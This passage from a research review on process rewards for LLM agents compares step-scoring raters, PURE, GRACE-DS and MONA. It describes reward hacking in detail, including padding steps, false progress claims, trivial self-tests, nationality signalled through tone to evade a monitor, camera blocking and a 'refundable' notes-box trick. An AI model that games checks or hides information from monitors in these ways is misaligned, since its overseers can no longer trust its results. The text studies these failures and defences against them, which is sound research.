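| Token targets, suggestions | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.0% |

Turn scores helped on Fine Cut and, at a fixed weight, did a lot of harm elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues offer one explanation based on how mixed the attempts are. If n₊ turns are good and n₋ are bad, they measure this as

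2 min(n₊, n₋) / (n₊ + n₋)

which is 0 if all the turns are of one kind and 1 if the two kinds are equally common. It was 0.65 for Fine Cut and 0.30 to 0.39 for the others. Separate scores for turns have more to correct in a mixed attempt.

The other factor was whether the agent still finished its work. With the fixed weight, the agent made more than three times as many tool calls as with the outcome reward alone. After about update 30, its turn scores kept rising while its outcome scores fell. Reducing the weight to zero kept much of the early benefit and avoided most of the unfinished attempts.

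The explanation based on mixed attempts fits the results, but the evidence covers only four types of task. The same judge also supplied the rewards and decided which turns were good. Fine Cut was the only type whose outcome score came entirely from a language model, and both that model and the turn judge belong to the Gemini family. The turn scores may have helped there partly because the two models give high scores to similar work.

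The 45% relative gain on Fine Cut is an absolute gain of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, measured on 26 validation tasks. Each result averages four evaluations of a trained model, which reduces noise from testing but not from differences between training runs. Agents trained with turn scores also looked at many more video frames, so the scores may have helped by encouraging this habit. Shuffling the scores among the turns of each attempt would test this. The poor results with token-level scores are weak evidence about how finely credit should be divided, because that training used no outcome reward.

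Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, report much larger gains with a rater they didn't train. Their method, DM-PRM, uses Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. After an attempt, Jev receives the complete record, including whether the agent succeeded, so it is an outcome-informed rater. It scores each step by estimating the probability that the step made progress. DM-PRM then subtracts the task's average score from each step's score, divides by the standard deviation and adds the result to the advantage.

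The policy was Qwen2.5 1.5B. The table shows success rates in percent without and with the step scores. Like GiGPO, GraphGPO already compares attempts that pass through the same state.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 → 90.0 | 63.7 → 92.9 | 59.1 → 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 → 91.3 | 86.6 → 93.5 | 66.1 → 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 → 94.0 | 88.3 → 93.6 | 73.8 → 75.9 |

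On ALFWorld, step scores helped in all three pairs of GRPO runs, which used the same training games. The runs with step scores also took more than a third fewer environment steps because the agents finished sooner, so extra sampling can't explain the gain. One likely reason for the faster learning is that step scores can separate a useful search from an action that does nothing, even when every attempt in a task group fails and GRPO has no signal. In the first round, this happened in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop.

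Fan and colleagues include a control that many studies lack. They replaced Jev with a simple rule that gave 0 to invalid, repeated or ineffective actions and 1 to all others. After 60 of the 150 rounds, success in familiar rooms was 11.4% with the rule, 37.1% with GRPO alone and 72.1% with Jev, in one run each. So adding step scores doesn't always help. But the rule isn't a substitute for shuffled scores, because the agent could get high scores from it by looking around without making progress.

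The WebShop experiments show that accurate scores can still give the wrong credit. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases scored 0.08 on average and its searches 0.46, while the average for all steps was 0.20. Rewarding each step relative to that overall average taught the agent to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches. The credit for each kind of action then adds up to zero, so the 13-point gain over GRPO can't come from a general preference for one kind. This gain is therefore better evidence that the scores distinguish usefully between steps than the larger gain on ALFWorld, where going somewhere new always had an advantage over looking around. However, Jev had access to the outcome, and its WebShop instructions were to treat the purchased product as the right one if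 the attempt had succeeded, so part of the credit comes from the outcome rather than from independent judgement of the step.

The title's claim goes well beyond these results, which cover one decision model, one small policy and two well-known text benchmarks. Jev's training data are also unknown. The researchers used the same model for both benchmarks but changed the question, the record format, the weight and the comparison method. They chose the WebShop question from four versions after pilot training runs. The questions also contain much human knowledge about the tasks, for example that opening an unsearched cupboard counts as progress. Jev needed no labeled steps, which is useful, but someone still had to describe what a good step looks like in each environment.

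Liu and colleagues found gains with iStar, and Ma and colleagues found gains with RePro, but these results also don't show how much of the gains depends on crediting the right steps.

### Replacing the outcome reward

A rater could in principle replace the verifier entirely. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that normally trains a critic alongside the policy. All the experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and none involved an agent.

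They first trained a policy and a critic with a verifier, then froze the critic and continued training the policy. For the reward, they took the critic's forecast at the last token, corrected it for the critic's bias against long solutions, and rounded it to 0 or 1. This reward agreed with the verifier on 93.4% of a sample of solutions. The critic's forecasts at earlier tokens served as the baseline.

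Over 300 updates in this stage, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 40.0% to 41.1% with the critic's reward and to 41.8% with the verifier's. Li and colleagues conclude that the critic matches the verifier, but the starting policy had already been through 700 updates with the verifier, which left little room for a difference to appear. On AIME 2026, a set of competition problems, the verifier's run ended at 21.7% and the three runs with the critic's reward averaged 21.2%, the same as the starting accuracy. On AMC 2023, both ended slightly below their starting accuracy. The main comparison doesn't include a policy trained on random rewards, which might have reached similar accuracy.

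The method also doesn't remove the need for labels. Preparing the critic took about 560,000 verifier-checked solutions, while 300 updates of ordinary training use about 307,000. The method would save labels only if developers reused the critic for much longer or on problems without known answers.

Forecasts have a clearer advantage when attempts don't finish, since a verifier has no answer to check. Li and colleagues cut off solutions at 4,096 tokens, which left about half unfinished. During training, average accuracy on AIME 2026 and AMC 2023 was 47.6% with rewards from the critic and 46.6% with rewards from the verifier, and the critic run used 19% fewer GPU-hours. A verifier run with a 5,120-token limit reached 48.3% but used 47% more GPU-hours than the critic run.

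With a much shorter limit of 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1% of solutions were complete, and accuracy fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. The critic could barely rank attempts at the same problem at that length (AUROC 0.60, compared with 0.84 at 4,096 tokens). The run also used the critic's score without the corrections, which may account for part of the fall. Replacing the outcome with an early forecast could be just as risky for an agent that spends its first 20 steps opening files.

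### A student rater and its teacher as rewards for the same agent

None of these studies compares training an agent on a hindsight teacher's step scores with training the same agent on scores from a student rater that learned from that teacher. The closest is a small test on ALFWorld by Fan and colleagues, who first asked Jev to consider everything earlier in the record, then reworded the question to point out that Jev could see what happened next and to give credit for moves the agent later used. After 60 rounds, success in familiar rooms was about the same (72.1% with the original question and 72.9% with the new one), but success in unfamiliar rooms was lower with the new question (77.1%, compared with 82.9%). Jev read the complete record both times, so neither version was a prefix-only rater, and each result comes from a single run.

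In theory, a perfect student would give the policy the same average update as its teacher. Let z be the teacher's score for action a, used as that action's reward, and suppose that the student has learned the average score E[z | h, a]. Then

E[∇log π(a | h) z] = E[∇log π(a | h) E[z | h, a]]

because the gradient term depends only on the history and the action. This holds even if the teacher is biased. The student's scores would just be less noisy.

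Real students make errors and go out of date, while a teacher can read each new attempt to the end. A useful experiment would therefore train the agent in four ways: with the outcome reward alone, and with that reward plus the teacher's scores, the student's scores, or the student's scores shuffled within each attempt. Each version would need several runs with the same number of attempts. In at least one version, the student would also need to retrain on the agent's latest attempts.

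## Can an agent exploit the rater, and does hiding outcomes prevent it?

A policy that trains on a rater's scores learns to earn high scores, which isn't always the same as doing the task well. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy earns a high reward in a way the designer didn't want. An agent that collects raw scores can earn more just by adding steps, as in the earlier example of reloading the results page. It can also fake progress, for example by writing "I have confirmed that this fare is refundable" without opening the fare conditions. Or it can reach situations missing from the rater's training data, where a high score may be meaningless.

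### Adding up the scores or taking the lowest

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that agents exploit the rater mainly because step scores are added up. They trained a prefix-only rater for mathematics on PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels. In their method, PURE, the credit for a step is the lowest score from that step to the end, and steps after the lowest-scoring one get no credit. PURE borrows this idea from how people choose among finished solutions, often judging each by its worst step.

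If the flight agent's three steps score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the sum is 2.4 and the minimum is 0.7. Ten more checks of the search results, each scoring 0.8, raise the sum to 10.4 but leave the minimum at 0.7.

In practice, PURE uses a soft version of the minimum. It replaces each score r_i with

r*_i = r_i × exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

and then adds up the new scores from each step onwards. The smaller T is, the more of the weight goes to the lowest score. The table shows a wrong solution from their training, in which the first three steps only discuss how to approach the problem. The rater gave negative scores to the incorrect steps. The last column applies the formula with T = 0.1, the value in their training runs.

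| Step | Score | Credit, sum | Credit, PURE with T = 1 | Credit, PURE with T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
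| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

When the rewards are summed, this failed solution teaches the policy to plan more and solve less, and policies did end up writing plans without ever working out an answer. PURE instead discourages the whole solution. Cheng and colleagues point out that step 5, the first mistake, gets the largest penalty in their illustration, which uses T = 1. At the setting they trained with, however, the four good steps before it get the same penalty. PURE therefore seems to work by removing the reward for padding rather than by separating good steps from bad ones.

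Training with the sum collapsed at step 25, even when the policy also got a verifier's reward on some problems. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, lower than the untrained model's 39.5%. With PURE, the policy reached 49.3% without a verifier, compared with 48.3% for a policy trained on the verifier alone. It reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% as many training steps.

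Then, at step 270, the rater's rewards went up while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had started to answer with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. The rater reads only the prefix, so it scored these as harmless openings and had no way to tell that no solution would follow. The minimum makes this worse, since an extra step can lower an attempt's score but can never raise it. An agent trained this way might learn to take one safe action and stop. (A prefix-only rater could probably avoid this particular mistake if stopping counted as a step that it had to score.)

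### Data-science agents that chase the score

*GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) compared process reward with hidden test results for agents that build prediction models from tables of data. The process reward is 55% measured performance on validation data, 15% plan quality and 30% the results of hand-written checks on the code and working process, minus some penalties. It doesn't come from a learned rater. Serious violations, such as training on the validation data, set the reward to zero. A hidden test then scores the final model once, on a scale where 0 is a trivial baseline and 1 is a reference model.

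The agents don't see the exact checks. If they did, an agent could satisfy a check by counting the missing values in a table and then do nothing about them.

In the stress tests, the researchers told agents to pursue the reward. The table shows the change relative to normal instructions, under which hidden-test quality was about 0.75.

| Instructions | Change in process reward | Change in hidden-test quality |
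|---|---|---|
| Maximize the reward, with the criteria hidden | +0.003 | −0.050 |
| Maximize the reward, with the names of the public criteria | +0.014 | −0.039 |
| Treat the reward as the only goal and don't solve the task | −0.027 | −0.083 |

In the first two rows, reward rose slightly while quality fell, which is the pattern of reward hacking, but the changes are small. The third row is a weak test of the checks because agents told not to solve the task evidently solved much of it anyway, achieving a quality of 0.664. In 10 of the 40 model-task combinations, this version gained some reward that the checks failed to prevent, although the average gain over all 40 was only 0.008.

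All of these agents were prompted rather than trained on the reward. Training tries thousands of variations and reinforces those that raise the reward, so it should find exploits that a prompted agent misses. More than half of the reward also comes from real performance, which limits how far it can drift from quality, but a learned step score has no such component.

More worryingly, a developer who used the process reward to choose between workflows would have picked the worst one. Agents that worked without defined stages had the highest average process reward (0.647) but the lowest overall quality (0.527). Their quality was low mainly because 31% of their attempts didn't end in a valid submission. The best workflow had a process reward of 0.600 and a quality of 0.754. Within a single task, however, reward and quality mostly rose together, with an average rank correlation of about 0.3.

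### What the usual defenses stop

**Keeping the outcome reward.** When Cheng and colleagues gave the verifier the answers to 800 of their 8,000 problems, PURE trained stably and average accuracy rose to 53.3%. Nearly all of the gain over using the rater or the verifier alone came from one benchmark, AMC 2023. Without it, the three averages are within a point of one another. Two other models gained 2.7 and 3.8 points over the verifier alone, so the combination probably does help. But the protection depends on how heavily the rater's scores are weighted. With those scores doubled, another run collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the first warning signs. The policy had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, so the verifier accepted them. Using a detector to count repetitive solutions as wrong barely helped, because the policy began producing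 kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

Rewards computed by a program can also go wrong on their own. Verma's (2026) book on training against such rewards, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions one that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Clipping each score limits how much an agent can earn from one badly scored step, but not how many such steps it can take. With a cap of 0.1 per step, forty useless checks still earn 4 points, four times the reward for a successful booking. Capping the total of the step scores at 0.5 would keep a failed attempt from beating a successful one, but an agent that can't succeed would still have a reason to add useless steps until it reached the cap.

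**Score differences.** Under the conditions described earlier, potential-based shaping removes the reward for looping through the same states. But it doesn't change which policy is best, so it can't help if the best way to pass the final check is to exploit a flaw in that check.

**Retraining the rater.** Choudhury retrains his rater in every cycle, and Cheng and colleagues consider this essential, though they haven't tried it. Of these four defenses, only this one teaches the rater about unfamiliar situations. A rater trained on empty answers marked wrong should stop scoring them highly. The policy can still exploit the rater between updates, and each update needs new labels. If those labels are final results, the rater also learns to treat attempts that fooled the final check as successes.

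### Rewarding foresight instead of results

So far, we have assumed that the final check is reliable. But it could be a check that only searches the confirmation page for the word "refundable", on a page that repeats whatever the agent types into a notes box. The agent could then type "refundable" in the box and buy the $240 fare. The note has no effect until the agent books a fare, and the $240 fare usually fails the check without the note, but the two together pass.

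Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove the incentive for schemes like this, even if nobody recognizes them. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with

r_MONA(h, a) = r_I(h, a) + r_A(h, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval, a judgment of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer gives it without seeing what the action leads to, and no later reward flows back. An overseer who sees no point in the note doesn't approve of it, and the note gets no credit when the booking passes. The overseer doesn't have to notice that the note is part of a trick. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones that make sense to the overseer at each step.

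The protection covers only schemes that need more than one step. A single action that misleads the overseer is still rewarded, as the flight agent's false claim to have read the conditions would be. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In each, the MONA agent and the ordinary agent got the same rewards and differed only in whether training credited earlier steps with later rewards.

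In the programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a function and then wrote the function. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much they covered. The reward for the function depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

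In the loan task, the model first summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. This almost never triggered the monitor, and it made the agent's decisions more accurate than they could have been without the hidden information. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agent's performance dropped steeply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

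In the last environment, Camera Dropbox, the agent should push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

Agents trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary ones. This is a benefit when the extra reward comes from hacking, but MONA agents also miss good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players first thought was a mistake. They prove that the loss disappears if the overseer's approval of each action equals its value under the best possible policy, but an overseer that knew those values would have little need for the agent's help. For the AI systems of early 2025, they recommended better monitoring instead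 of MONA.

### Does a student rater inherit the protection?

A student rater is much like MONA's overseer, since it reads the history and the action and gives its score before anything else happens. But the labels it learns from usually come from finished attempts, and Farquhar and colleagues say that approval shouldn't depend on the observed consequences of actions. They explicitly exclude several automatic methods of labeling steps, including Math-Shepherd's.

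Suppose that an agent passes 70% of the time after a good search, and always passes if it then types "refundable" into the notes. A rater trained on these results will score the note 1.0, which is 0.3 above average, because such notes tend to come before a pass. It can do this without any information about how the trick works. An agent trained on the rater's immediate scores gets the extra 0.3 as soon as it types the note, so it can learn the first half of the scheme without any later reward.

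The result at the end of the previous section makes this argument exact. A perfect student gives the policy the same average update as its labels would, and if those labels are the current policy's final rewards, this is the same update as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Hiding the outcome from the student therefore doesn't change the policy's incentive. Any protection would have to come from the student's errors or from its being out of date. A student frozen before any agent discovered the note has no examples of it, but retraining the student on newer trajectories supplies them.

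Farquhar and colleagues discuss a similar problem with using a prediction market for approval. Traders who noticed the nationality hidden in a loan summary would forecast a high final reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without understanding why. The same problem can arise with a rater that forecasts outcomes, because it automates what the traders do.

Another experiment comes close to settling the question. In the loan task, it replaced the overseer's approval with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task from each summary. The agent still trained only on this immediate signal, but the hacking came back. The summary's tone influenced the frozen model's decisions, and the agent learned to exploit that, even though the frozen model had not learned to cooperate.

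This approval is the kind of label a student rater would learn from if its developer used continuations, but it isn't a student's score. A student might have missed something as subtle as tone, and then the agent would have had nothing to exploit.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) trained the overseer. One simple classifier estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behavior, another estimated how likely it was to belong to the hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of attempts, compared with 99.9% in the published results with exact approval. With ordinary training, the agent had hacked 91.5% of the time. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. Heath acknowledges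 that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. The classifiers were also trained on labels that identified the hack, whereas a student trained on final rewards would learn to score the same hack highly.

The claim that outcome-trained raters lose MONA's protection is therefore an inference. The algebra and the frozen-model experiment both support it, but neither study trained a student on outcomes that included an exploit and then trained a new agent on the student's immediate scores. The loan task would suit this test because changing the nationality shows whether the agent is cheating.

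The inference also applies to some student raters more than others. The reviewer in *Beyond Corrected Actions* receives a reference solution and the conversation up to the step under review, but not the outcome of the attempt. A student trained on its labels would be much closer to MONA's overseer. To match MONA's setup, though, the developer would also have to leave out the final reward, which most of the agent systems described so far add to the step scores. When that reward reaches every step, it credits the note regardless of the rater's score.

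Training a rater on labels that ignore outcomes also doesn't stop a policy from exploiting it. PURE's rater was trained on human judgments of whether each step was correct, and the policy still learned to earn high scores by writing "Happy Birthday."

### Auditing what the rater learned from

One reply is that a developer can search the attempts in a student rater's training data, correct the labels and test the rater's scores before the rater influences any agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, reinforces an exploit as soon as the policy finds it.

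Marking the attempts that an audit catches as failures corrects the rater better than deleting them. Suppose that 100 attempts in the data contain the note, that all of them passed, and that an audit finds 90 of them. If the developer deletes those 90, the remaining ten all passed, so the average label for the note is still 1. If the developer marks the 90 as failures, the average drops to 0.1, compared with 0.7 for an ordinary attempt. In this example, the audit needs to catch only a little over 30% of the cases to bring the note's average below that of an ordinary attempt. The rater then also gives lower scores to the cases that the audit missed, as long as they look similar to the ones it caught. This is an advantage over filtering rewards one attempt at a time.

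However, the audit has to find some cases, and MONA is meant for exploits that nobody recognizes. In the loan task, a monitor read every summary and did not detect the hidden signal, so an audit by the same monitor would have found nothing to relabel.

A developer could look for suspicious scores instead of suspicious attempts by comparing the outcome-trained rater's scores with those of a judge that has never seen an outcome. The note would stand out because the rater would score it far higher than the judge could justify. A move like AlphaGo's would stand out for the same reason, so someone would still have to work out whether the gap came from an exploit or from a good move the judge didn't recognize.
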